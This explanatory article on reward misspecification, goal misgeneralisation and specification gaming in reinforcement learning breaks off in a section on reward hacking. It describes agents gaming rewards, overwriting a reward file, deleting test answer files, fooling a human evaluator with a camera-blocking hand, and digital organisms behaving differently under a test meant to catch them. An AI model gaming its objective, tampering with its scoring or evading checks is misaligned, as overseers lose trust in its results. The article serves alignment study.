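# Specification gaming, curiosity and empowerment as outer misalignment in reinforcement learning

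## Reinforcement learning, reward functions and outer misalignment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The reward is a number set by a rule that designers write, called the reward function. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent over many attempts so that it collects more reward. Researchers have trained agents this way to play Atari video games from the screen and the score, and chatbot developers use a variant in which the reward comes from people's ratings.

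A reward function is the designers' attempt to specify the task they want done. Where the attempt falls short, an agent can score well and still defeat the purpose of the task, like the boat in a racing game that circles for points and never finishes the race. Researchers call such behaviour specification gaming, and they call the mismatch between the reward and the intended task outer misalignment. Curiosity and empowerment, two general-purpose rewards, raise a related problem because neither refers to a task that a designer has in mind. Curiosity rewards an agent for finding what it cannot predict or has not seen, and empowerment rewards it for control over its own future. Whether that makes them misaligned depends a good deal on how one defines the terms.

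### States, actions, policies and returns

*A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) describes the standard formal model, the Markov decision process. At each time step *t*, the agent is in a state *s*ₜ, a description of its situation, and takes an action *a*ₜ. The environment returns a reward *r*ₜ and a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state.

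A hypothetical mail robot works in a corridor of six squares, numbered from the left. It starts on square 2 with one letter, and its only actions are "left" and "right". The addressee's office is on square 6. Square 1 has a pigeonhole, from which a clerk will take the letter to the office the next day. The designer sets a reward of 10 for delivery to the office, 2 for delivery to the pigeonhole and 0 for every other step. Either delivery ends the episode.

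A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less. The discounted return is the sum *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + … With γ = 0.9, a robot that walks right to the office receives nothing for three moves and 10 on the fourth, for a return of 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. A robot that walks left to the pigeonhole gets 2 at once. An optimal policy is one whose expected return no other policy beats, and here it is to go right from every square. If γ is 0.5, though, going right from the starting square returns only 0.5³ × 10 = 1.25, so going left is better. The choice of γ therefore determines how far the robot will walk for a better delivery, even if the designer chose it for convenience.

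The robot does not know these sums in advance. Many algorithms estimate them with a value function, which gives the expected return from a state, or from an action taken in that state. An action's estimated value is its immediate reward plus γ times the estimated value of the state it leads to. Moving right from square 5 is worth 10, so moving right is worth 9 from square 4, 8.1 from square 3 and 7.29 from square 2. The robot learns these values backwards along the corridor, one square at a time, but only after it has reached the office at least once.

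### Sparse rewards and the case for intrinsic ones

An untrained robot moves at random. In the six-square corridor, it reaches the office before the pigeonhole in one episode out of five. In a corridor of 101 squares, it does so in one out of a hundred. If the office door has a keypad with four buttons and a ten-press code, a random sequence opens it about once in a million tries. Meanwhile, the robot gets a reward of 2 from the pigeonhole in almost every episode, so the learning algorithm trains it to go there.

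A reward is sparse when the agent receives it only after a long sequence of specific actions. The usual example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player moves between rooms, picks up keys and torches, and scores only for finding an object or reaching an exit. Simple exploration methods, such as usually taking the best-known action and occasionally a random one, work well where almost every action earns a reward. Aubret and colleagues consider sparse environments nearly impossible to solve with such methods, since the agent gets no feedback on which actions are improvements.

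A designer can respond by adding rewards by hand, such as a small one for every step towards the office. This takes expert knowledge and often introduces new errors. In a building with walls and dead ends, rewarding real progress requires knowing the shortest path, and a designer who can compute it has already solved the navigation problem.

The alternative is an intrinsic reward, which the agent's software computes from the agent's own predictions, experience or options. Aubret and colleagues contrast it with the extrinsic or task reward, a fixed function of the environment that does not depend on the agent's past experience. They compare a student who does mathematics homework out of interest with a classmate who does it for the grade. The mail robot might receive a curiosity reward for each new square it visits and each keypad response it fails to predict. It would receive an empowerment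 reward for standing where its actions can bring about many different outcomes. Either reward could draw the robot past the pigeonhole long before it had received any reward from the office.

Such a reward requires no expert, and the same formula can be used for a corridor, a video game or a robot arm because it contains nothing about any particular task. For the same reason, it may not express anything that a designer wants.

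### Aim, reward and goal

It is easy to confuse the designer's aim, the reward function and the trained agent's goal. The designer's aim is for the letter to reach the right person today. The reward function specifies the rewards, 10, 2 and 0, and the conditions for each. The trained agent's goal is the outcome its behaviour steers towards. That might be reaching the office or reaching the right-hand end of the corridor, and as long as the office is at the right-hand end, nobody can tell which by watching the agent.

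Outer misalignment is a gap between the designer's aim and the reward function. It comes in degrees. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) calls a reward misspecified to the extent that it fails to match its designer's actual preferences. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) similarly describes a gap between the ideal specification, which the designer intended, and the design specification, which the designer implemented. Inner misalignment is a gap between the reward function and the goal the trained agent acts on. An agent can have both at once (Bengio et al., 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*).

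Hubinger, van Merwijk, Mikulik, Skalse and Garrabrant introduced the two terms in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), where "inner" had a narrower meaning. The paper treats training as a search for neural network settings that score well on a criterion called the base objective. In reinforcement learning, this is generally the expected return. The search may sometimes find a network that itself runs a search, for example by comparing plans and picking the best. Such a network is a mesa-optimiser, and the criterion it uses to choose is its mesa-objective. Training, rather than a programmer, determines the mesa-objective by keeping whatever criterion happened to do well on the training cases.

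Hubinger and colleagues define outer alignment as closing the gap between the programmers' intention and the base objective, and inner alignment as closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. Their toy example is an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in training. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the agent may head for the furniture.

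On this account, a system is an optimiser only if it searches internally. A bottle cap is not an optimiser, because it keeps water in the bottle without searching for anything. An agent consisting only of learned habits therefore has no mesa-objective, and it cannot be inner-misaligned in the 2019 sense however badly it behaves. Evan Hubinger kept this restriction in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020) and proposed "objective robustness" for the broader property. Failures of the broader kind became known as goal misgeneralisation.

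### Goal misgeneralisation in experiments

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. The researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels in which the only reward is 10 points for touching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still dodged enemies and jumped obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end, even though the reward was specified correctly. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, which suggests that the agents had seen too few examples to distinguish the coin from its usual location.

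An agent can learn to pursue a proxy that is only imperfectly correlated with reward. In another game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and opening each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. In a test with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which delayed its reward without increasing it.

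Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by two conditions. The agent earns little reward in the new environment, and its path through that environment is more probable on the assumption that it is pursuing some reward than on the assumption that it is an arbitrary mechanism. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add that the agent must still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, or at least that a little further tuning would make it so. Neither definition requires a search inside the network. For Shah and colleagues, behaviour is consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as carrying out that goal well, and the agent need not represent the goal or desire it. (Some researchers go further and deny that trained agents aim at reward at all.)

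Shah and colleagues also show why it matters to distinguish skilful pursuit of the wrong goal from ordinary breakdown. They took an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner, and paired it with a partner that visited them in the wrong order. The agent still followed its partner and accumulated penalties, even though it could observe them. When the experimenters instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. An agent that does nothing in this game scores about zero, so the agent did worse when it skilfully pursued the wrong goal than when it broke down.

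### A second usage, for hand-written rewards

Steven Byrnes, in *The technical alignment problem* (revised January 2026), applies the same two terms to a different kind of system, a future agent built somewhat like a brain. People write the agent's reward function as source code, and over its lifetime the agent learns a value function that estimates how good each plan is. Outer alignment means that the reward code matches the designer's intentions. Inner alignment means that the learned value function matches the reward code, so that a plan looks good to the agent when carrying it out would bring reward.

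Human beings illustrate how the two versions differ. In the 2019 version, evolution is the search, genetic fitness is the base objective, and what people want is the mesa-objective, so a decision not to have children may be a sign of inner misalignment. In Byrnes's version, the genome corresponds to the programmers' code, and the innate drives in it, such as pain being bad and eating when hungry being good, are the reward function. What a person comes to value through experience corresponds to the learned value function. An inborn taste for sugar is therefore part of the mesa-objective in the 2019 version, because the search produced it, but part of the reward function in Byrnes's version.

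The classification of an inborn curiosity also depends on which usage is chosen. The choice matters less for the curiosity and empowerment rewards used in reinforcement learning. Researchers write these rewards down and train on them, so they count as the base objective in one scheme and as reward code in the other. Under both schemes, a mismatch between these rewards and the designer's aim is outer misalignment.

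### A test for sorting failures

Hubinger's 2020 essay defines an objective as outer-aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, given perfect training and unlimited data, is trying to do what people want. This definition gives a practical test of whether the reward function is at fault for a bad behaviour. It is at fault if the behaviour would still score highest when the reward is computed exactly as the designer wrote it and training reaches the optimum. Otherwise, the behaviour has another cause.

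Suppose the mail robot's designer simplifies the reward to 10 whenever the tray becomes empty. The robot then drops every letter in the pigeonhole, because that now gives a return of 10, compared with 7.29 for walking to the office. More training or a better tray sensor would not change this choice, so the behaviour is a case of outer misalignment.

If we restore the original reward and move the trained robot to a building where the office is at the left-hand end, it steers skilfully round the furniture to the right-hand end and stops there, with the letter still in its tray. This is goal misgeneralisation, because the reward function gives no reward for that behaviour in this building, and an agent trained to the optimum on both buildings would not do it.

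Suppose the robot's reward is stored as a number in a file on the office network, and the robot learns to overwrite that number with a million. The robot has tampered with the reward channel to get a reward, when a flawless mechanism would have given it none.

Finally, suppose the keypad is on the office door of the six-square corridor, and the robot never worked out the code and keeps using the pigeonhole for 2. Even with the delay from ten key presses, delivering to the office would return 0.9¹³ × 10, or about 2.5. The robot therefore falls short of the optimum in the building where it trained, even though its reward function favours the office. This is simply a failure to learn, the problem that intrinsic rewards are meant to fix.

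Because Hubinger's definition covers every optimal policy, a bad behaviour that ties for the highest score still counts against the reward function. The mail robot's reward doesn't depend on whether the walls get scratched, so a robot that scrapes along the paint and one that keeps clear of it both earn 7.29. Both are optimal, so the reward fails the definition even if training happens to produce a careful robot.

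Richard Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022) sorts failures in nearly the same way, by how a trained agent behaves in a new environment. Incompetent behaviour is a failure of capability. Competent but undesirable behaviour is an outer failure if the original reward function would score it highly, and an inner failure if it would score it low.

Researchers disagree most about how to classify tampering. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) distinguishes reward gaming, which exploits a misspecified reward function, from reward tampering, which interferes with the process that computes the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter et al., 2019) keeps this distinction but places its work on tampering entirely under outer alignment. Bengio and colleagues treat tampering as a kind of goal misgeneralisation, and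 Ngo puts it in a separate category.

Whether tampering counts as outer misalignment depends largely on what "the reward" refers to. Everitt and colleagues distinguish the intended reward from the observed reward, which is the number that reaches the agent after passing through sensors, code and any user updates. Overwriting the file is a very effective way to maximise the observed reward, so if the observed reward is the objective, the objective is at fault and the failure is outer misalignment. If the objective is the formula as written, overwriting the file earns nothing. The test above uses the formula as written, so it treats tampering as separate from outer misalignment.

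Byrnes defines inner misalignment as inaccuracy in the value function, but a value function that predicted the observed reward perfectly would rate a plan to hack the reward channel very highly. Improving inner alignment can therefore make the agent worse. Here Byrnes sets aside the distinction between inner and outer alignment and judges each change by whether it brings the agent closer to what the designer intended.

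### Where the line blurs

The test needs a reward function that assigns a definite reward in the new situation. A program that checks for contact with a coin does this in any CoinRun level, but human judgement often does not. For example, a supervisor who rewards the mail robot by pressing a button after each good delivery might be tricked into approving a delivery. The reward for that delivery is high if the reward is the button press, which makes the failure outer, but low if the reward is the supervisor's informed opinion, which makes the failure inner. Hubinger has conceded that the original reward function may not be well defined over the whole world, and that outer alignment starts to break down as a concept where the function is not well defined.

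Ngo proposes a way around this problem. Rewards that the agent never received cannot have shaped it, so Ngo asks how much the rewards given in training would have had to change to prevent the misbehaviour. If correcting a few of them would have been enough, the failure is outer misalignment. If the learning algorithm was so strongly biased towards the bad goal that hardly any change to the rewards would have helped, it is inner misalignment. This matches how engineers look for causes, but most failures are partly outer and partly inner, so the distinction becomes a scale with no obvious dividing point.

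Others count more failures as outer. The essay *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* argues that, once training has successfully optimised its objective, any failure to generalise from training to deployment is an outer failure. *Alignment of Language Agents* also points in that direction, since it counts the training environment and the learning algorithm as parts of the specification, along with the reward function. On this broad reading, the CoinRun designers misspecified the task by putting every coin in the same place. The reading is coherent, but it leaves few failures to call "inner" and obscures the practical difference between fixing a reward and varying the training levels. The narrower reading remains common. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, separates goal misspecification, where the stated goal is an imperfect proxy for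 the intended one, from goal misgeneralisation, where a model draws the wrong general lesson from its training data.

The hardest case for the test is a reward that depends on the agent's own internal state. Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on the agent's visible actions and the state of the world. Almost all rewards in the reinforcement learning literature are of this type, including those for winning at chess and balancing a pole. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes notes that the rare exception in mainstream use is the reward for curiosity or novelty. Byrnes believes that non-behaviorist rewards are the only hope for safe brain-like systems, but that curiosity in particular makes safety problems worse. Byrnes also accepts that the division into outer and inner misalignment sometimes fails for non-behaviorist rewards.

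Under a curiosity reward, the highest-scoring behaviour cannot be identified without specifying what the agent already knows. When the mail robot presses a key on the office keypad, it receives a high reward on the first day, because it cannot yet predict the response, and no reward once it can. Two robots pressing the same key from the same square therefore receive different rewards if they have learned different things.

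Counting the contents of the robot's predictor as part of the state of the world repairs the test. The reward is then an ordinary function of the state, but what the robot learns or avoids learning now affects its reward. A robot that kept its predictor from improving in order to keep collecting reward would be exploiting the reward as written, which is outer misalignment. It would also be interfering with part of the system that computes the reward, which is tampering.

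In theory, empowerment is a behaviorist reward in Byrnes's terms, because its exact value depends on the state and on how the world responds to the agent's possible actions. But if an agent has to estimate empowerment from a learned model of the world, the estimate also depends on the agent's internals.

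## The catalogue of specification gaming

The best-known evidence that a reward can fail to capture what its designer wanted is a public list of examples of specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Its everyday example is a student who copies a classmate's homework to get the answers right. *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, a guide from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, gives the example of a captive dolphin in Mississippi that learned it would get fish for bringing rubbish to its handler. The dolphin stored rubbish in a corner of its pool and tore off small pieces, which earned it more fish.

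Krakovna and colleagues use "specification" broadly, to cover the training environment and any auxiliary rewards as well as the main reward. Specification gaming therefore differs somewhat from outer misalignment. In some of the cases on the list, the reward was fine and the simulator was faulty. Gaming is also something an agent does, so outer misalignment can exist without it.

### How the list grew

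In April 2018 Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, merged several collections into one spreadsheet of 30 cases of specification gaming. Some came from lists kept by the writer Gwern Branwen and the researchers Catherine Olsson and Alex Irpan. Others came from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), which collects stories from people who breed programs and simulated creatures by mutation and selection. Krakovna also posted a form for anyone to submit cases, and by April 2020 the list had around 60.

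A copy of the spreadsheet titled *Specification Gaming Examples* has 62 entries, the newest from 2021. A later copy, which circulates under the misleading title *Goal Misgeneralisation*, has 69, the newest from 2023. The live list may be longer now.

An entry must clearly be a hack, not just a poor solution. A mail robot that drops every letter in the same pigeonhole because it is rewarded for an empty tray would qualify, but one that never works out a keypad code would not.

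Of the 69 entries in the later copy, 29 involve reinforcement learning and 26 involve evolutionary methods. Most of the rest concern language models or older game-playing programs. In an evolutionary method, the designer writes a fitness function that scores each candidate to determine which ones reproduce. This function serves the same purpose as a reward function and fails in the same ways.

### Rewards for intermediate steps

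The most famous entry is the boat race from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most people would take the aim of the video game CoastRunners to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. However, the game awards points for hitting targets laid out along the route, not for progress round the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the aim, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

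The trained agent found an isolated lagoon and turned in a large circle there, timing its movement to knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but it still scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

Krakovna and colleagues describe the targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward that designers add to guide an agent towards the final outcome. But in OpenAI's account, the points were the game's existing score. OpenAI's mistake was to use that score as a proxy for winning races.

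The obvious repair, a bonus for finishing, is hard to get right because the size needed depends on the length of the episode, which has nothing to do with what the designer wants from a racing boat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an episode lasts 1,000 steps and each target is worth one point. A boat that races takes the whole episode to finish the course and hits 20 targets on the way. A boat that circles hits 3 targets every 30 steps, so it completes 33 circles and collects 99 points. The bonus must therefore exceed 79 points before racing becomes the best policy. If the designer doubles the episode to 2,000 steps, racing still hits 20 targets but circling collects 198 points, so the bonus must exceed 178.

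These thresholds assume that the boat either races from the start or circles to the end. In the longer episode, it could also circle for 1,000 steps and then race, earning 99 points for circling and 20 for racing, plus the bonus. That beats racing at once by 99 points, whatever the bonus. A bonus of 200 would therefore make the boat finish, but as late as possible, although the aim was to finish quickly. A penalty of 0.2 points for every step before the finish would work better. Circling earns only about 0.1 points a step, so the boat would lose points by circling, and racing at once would be the best policy even without a bonus.

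Discounting makes the problem much worse. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away is multiplied by about 0.00004. In the 1,000-step episode, circling has a discounted return of about 10, while racing has a discounted return of about 2 before any bonus. The bonus would have to be around 180,000 to make up the difference.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, taught an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then to ride it to a goal. According to the list, the agent at one stage received a reward for staying upright and for getting closer to the goal, with no penalty for moving away. It learned to ride in a stable loop. If each lap takes the bicycle 10 metres closer to the goal and then 10 metres back, the agent collects the reward for 10 metres of progress on every lap without having to reach the goal.

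In the list, this loop goes around the goal. It could have been any loop except a circle centred on the goal, because the agent's distance from the goal would then never change and it would get no reward for progress.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced some well-known bugs of this kind to shaping rewards that are not potential-based. A potential-based reward depends only on the change in a score assigned to each state, such as closeness to the goal. Riding away then loses as much reward as riding back gains, so a loop gains nothing overall. The list also includes a soccer robot that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to vibrate against it. That story is second-hand, since the list's only source for it is a citation in the paper by Ng and colleagues.

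### A measurement in place of the aim

In the Lego case, the task was to stack a red brick on a blue one. Krakovna and colleagues report that the agent earned reward for the height of the red brick's bottom face. Stacking is difficult, so the agent flipped the red brick over, which put its bottom face on top. To rule this out, the reward would also have to require the red brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick.

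The original paper is *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017). A simulated robot arm had 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds, to complete a stack. The agent made no progress from the normal starting position when it was rewarded only for a completed stack. The team therefore added smaller rewards for reaching the brick and grasping it, and an error in one of these rewards led to the flipped brick. The paper explains in a single clause that the software calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick.

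The same sentence lists two other failures. One agent gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. Another held on to it, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. Under the values the team describes, 0.25 for a grasped brick and 1 for a stacked one, letting go yields more reward over the remaining steps. An agent that held on would then have failed to learn the best policy, and a flaw in the reward would not be the cause. The team caught the mistake behind the famous failure during development, and policies trained with the corrected set-up stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 random starts.

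A second case shows how a correction can open a new loophole. Lehman and colleagues recount how Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump as high as possible. The fitness function first measured the greatest height of the creature's centre of gravity. Most creatures were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but some were motionless towers that scored well by being tall. Krcah then changed the function to measure how high the block that started nearest the ground rose above it. Some of the next creatures appeared to jump nearly ten times as high. When Krcah watched them, he saw that they had a heavy head on a long thin pole. They kicked off, fell head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air.

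GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving new versions and keeping those that pass the most tests. Researchers gave it a broken sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order. In another experiment, the tests compared the program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted those files. With nothing to compare against, the tests gave it and all the other candidates perfect scores. Returning an empty list exploits a badly written test, while deleting the answers interferes with the means of scoring and is closer to reward tampering. The catalogue traces both cases to a 2013 paper by Westley Weimer, who also co-wrote the 2018 collection.

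Charles Ofria encountered a subtler version while studying how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates. Ofria wanted to stop them from evolving faster replication, so the software paused at every mutation, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and removed any mutant that was faster than its parent. Replication rates rose anyway. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. After Ofria randomised the inputs, organisms evolved to skip the tasks that sped up their replication some of the time. One that skipped them half the time had an even chance of passing the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent instead of measuring them in a separate test.

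### Faults in the simulator

In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve control software for the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable, and the software sets the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. A good score required low stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied a force so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory and rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore recorded a violent stop as a perfectly gentle one. Feldt published the work in 1998.

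The Atari game Q\*bert contained a fault that even developers of the game had not known about. A team at the University of Freiburg used an evolutionary method to maximise the score. Their agent found a sequence of moves that completed the first level without advancing the game to the next. The platforms started to blink, and the agent collected points for as long as the episode lasted. The on-screen counter only goes up to 99,999, so it rolled over many times. The best published score rose from around 24,000 to nearly a million. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2018) reports that the cause of the fault is unknown.

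These two similar-looking cases differ under the first section's test, which applies the reward exactly as the designer wrote it. The Q\*bert agent passes because the game really did award those points, so the score was a bad proxy for playing the game well. Feldt's solutions fail because the fitness function rewarded low force, and without a fault in the software that computed the reward, these landings would have received a terrible score.

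Krakovna and colleagues argue that the problem underlying such cases is a false assumption about the environment, which a designer can make about the real world as well as a simulator. Someone who builds a traffic-routing agent might assume, for example, that the routing infrastructure has no security holes. The list also contains a case that involved no simulator. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported that a genetic algorithm meant to configure a physical circuit as an oscillator had instead produced a radio, which picked up an oscillating signal from nearby computers.

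### A fooled judge

Designers can avoid writing a reward formula by letting people judge the results. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues trained a model to predict human judgements of an agent's behaviour and used its predictions as the reward. One task was to grasp an object with a simulated robot hand. The agent learned to hover the hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the evaluator.

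The list describes a hand that "pretends" to grasp the object to "trick" the evaluator, but the result does not require any such intention. The evaluator saw a flat image from one angle and approved positions that looked like a grasp, so training made those positions more frequent. A view from the side would have revealed the gap between the hand and the object.

Software that judges success can make similar errors. In work that Avi Singh described in 2019, a robot arm had to push a green object onto a red marker. The reward came from an image classifier trained on pictures of success and failure. The arm moved into an odd position unlike any failure in the training pictures, and the classifier gave success a probability of 1.0 although the object was not on the marker.

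### A learned model exploited by its own agent

Some agents train inside a model of the world that another network has learned from experience. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a network to imitate a video game in which monsters shoot fireballs, and then trained an agent inside the imitation. The agent was rewarded for staying alive, which it was supposed to do by dodging the fireballs. According to a passage from the paper quoted in *Specification Gaming Examples*, the agent found ways of moving that in some runs kept the imitation monsters from firing at all. When a fireball did start to form, the agent could move in a way that made it vanish.

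The reward was correct here, but the model was wrong. In the real game the same movements have no such effect on the monsters, and the reward function would score them accordingly. This is therefore not outer misalignment under the narrow test, but it is specification gaming in the broad sense, because the training environment is part of the specification. The list has a related entry from Mishra and colleagues (2017) on planners that choose routes through the parts of the world their model predicts worst. For example, if a planner compares 100 plans that are each worth 5, and its model values 99 of them correctly but one at 50, the planner will choose the overvalued plan.

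### Clever solution or hack?

The rule for admitting cases to the list assumes that people can recognize a hack. Krakovna and colleagues compare the flipped brick with Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised Go experts and proved pivotal. Both solutions were unexpected and scored well. Krakovna and colleagues place them on a spectrum and concede that they have no objective way to distinguish hacks from legitimate solutions.

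The catalogues disagree about particular cases. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a real, reconfigurable chip to distinguish a high tone from a low one. It worked perfectly, but only at the temperature of the laboratory, and it got worse when Thompson switched off components not connected to the main circuit. The list includes this as specification gaming, while Lehman and colleagues put it under unexpected but valid solutions, along with a simulated six-legged robot. The robot's designers had asked for the fastest gait in which its feet never touch the ground, which they thought was impossible. The robot flipped over and walked on its elbows. Yet the list counts it as gaming when a simulated human body, rewarded for running, learned to hop and dive.

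Whether such behaviour counts as specification gaming depends on the designer's aim, so a description of the behaviour alone cannot settle it. AlphaGo's designers wanted it to win under the rules of Go and rewarded it for doing so, so a strange winning move could not defeat their purpose. Flipping a brick does defeat the designer's purpose if the aim is to build a stack. Thompson's circuit is a success if the aim was to learn what evolution can do with a chip, but it would be useless to a manufacturer because it relied on the peculiarities of one chip.

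The same people can even count the same behaviour as a success or a failure, depending on their purpose. Researchers often use Atari games to test whether an algorithm can maximise a given score, and Krakovna and colleagues point out that for this purpose it doesn't matter whether the agent exploits a loophole. The million points in Q\*bert are then a record, and would be a failure only if the researchers wanted an agent that plays the game as intended.

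So there is a principled line, but it is only as clear as the designer's aim, and designers often work out what they want only after seeing a result they did not want. One evolutionary method designed a lens system that met every formal requirement and outperformed earlier designs by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick because nobody had thought to limit the thickness. Any optician would have objected to such a lens in advance if asked. The elbow-walking robot is harder to judge, because its designers thought the result was impossible and so had no view about it. A judgement made afterwards can easily depend on whether the designer is pleased or annoyed.

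Measuring the result in a second way often helps to show whether a solution is an exploit. Babak Hodjat was testing a system on a problem in which a program has to forward the right input signal, and the system produced solutions that seemed to have too few rules to work. Hodjat's team suspected an exploit and ran one of these solutions on every possible case. It passed them all by using the order in which the software evaluated its rules. Krcah's pole creatures failed the equivalent check as soon as Krcah watched them move. But someone has to choose the second measurement, and the right choice depends on the aim. Thompson's circuit works on its own chip and would probably fail on another, which matters only if the circuit was meant to work on other chips.

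This is awkward for curiosity and empowerment rewards. Until someone says what the agent is for, there is no intended outcome, so none of its behaviour can count as a hack.

### What a list of selected cases can establish

A reward can look sensible and still be unsafe, and one well-documented case is enough to show this. The list has many such cases, often reported by the people who ran the experiments. The fault can lie, for example, in the reward, the simulator, the human judge or the learned model, and careful work on one of these does not protect the others.

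The quality of the evidence varies, however. The cases from OpenAI and from Popov and colleagues have first-hand written accounts. Lehman and colleagues gathered first-hand stories from researchers and describe the collection as fact-checked, and earlier papers also support many of the stories. For some, the list cites only the collection, as with a tic-tac-toe program whose extremely distant moves made its opponents run out of memory and crash. Other entries are anecdotes. The list cites a tweet for a robot vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backwards because it had no bumper sensors on its back, and a Hacker News comment for an image classifier that inferred the right labels from where the files sat on the hard drive.

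Anecdotes in this field sometimes turn out to be false. In a popular story, the US Army trained a neural network to spot tanks in photographs, and the network learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Gwern Branwen, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected versions going back to 1992 but could not find an original. The versions differ on whether the network separates American from Russian tanks or tanks from empty forest, and on whether the clue is the weather, the time of day or the way someone developed the film. Branwen concludes that the story probably began as a speculative question at a conference in the 1960s. The story is about biased data, not a faulty reward, and it is not on the list. But Branwen's advice that teachers drop untrue stories and use real ones also applies to the list, because people can at least learn something from real cases about how such failures happen.

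The list cannot show how common specification gaming is, because nobody knows how many agents researchers trained without incident over the same decades. Its contributors also chose striking cases. Lehman and colleagues picked 32 stories from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, and 14 of the 62 entries in *Specification Gaming Examples* draw on that collection. Some entries are also not independent of each other. Three come from Karl Sims's 1994 work on evolved creatures, and three from a single program that plays Nintendo games.

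Other biases work in the opposite direction and keep cases off the list. Researchers normally report the final, successful experiment and leave out the earlier failures, as Lehman and colleagues complain. The flipped brick is on record only because of one clause and a video. Hacks that nobody notices, which would be the most worrying kind, cannot be listed.

The true frequency could therefore be higher or lower than the list suggests. Krakovna and colleagues call these behaviours common, and Lehman and colleagues think that a fitness function that selects for the wrong thing is probably the most frequent surprise in their field. These are experts' impressions, and Lehman and colleagues propose a survey of how often researchers are surprised. Measuring the rate requires an experiment that counts every run, including those with no specification gaming, as researchers have since done with language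 models.

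## Why stronger optimisation exposes errors in a reward

An error in a reward does no harm until the agent finds behaviour that exploits it, and a weak agent may never find any. Suppose the mail robot now carries 20 letters on each round, and its designer gives it one point for every letter that leaves the tray. An untrained robot wanders and drops nothing. With some training, it walks from office to office and delivers 6 letters before its battery runs down. With much more training, it learns to tip the tray down the stairwell, which earns 20 points and delivers no letters.

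As long as the robot can manage only the first two kinds of behaviour, more points mean more delivered letters, so the designer has good reason to trust the reward. The formula stays the same, but the robot becomes capable of more kinds of behaviour.

People met this problem long before anyone trained an agent. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once they optimise it. Byrnes illustrates it with a story about a Soviet shoe factory that earned a bonus for the number of shoes it made from a limited supply of leather, so it made huge numbers of tiny children's shoes. Without such a bonus, the count was presumably a fair measure of output, because factories made shoes in the usual sizes.

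### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the problem a formal definition. It compares two reward functions in the same environment: the true reward, which captures what the designer wants, and the proxy. Let *J*(π) be the expected return of a policy π. The two rewards are hackable if the agent has two policies available, π and π′, such that

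*J*_proxy(π) < *J*_proxy(π′) and *J*_true(π) > *J*_true(π′).

A proxy and a true reward are hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Otherwise, the pair is unhackable. The mail robot's two rewards are hackable, because switching from walking to tipping raises its points from 6 to 20 and cuts its deliveries from 6 to none.

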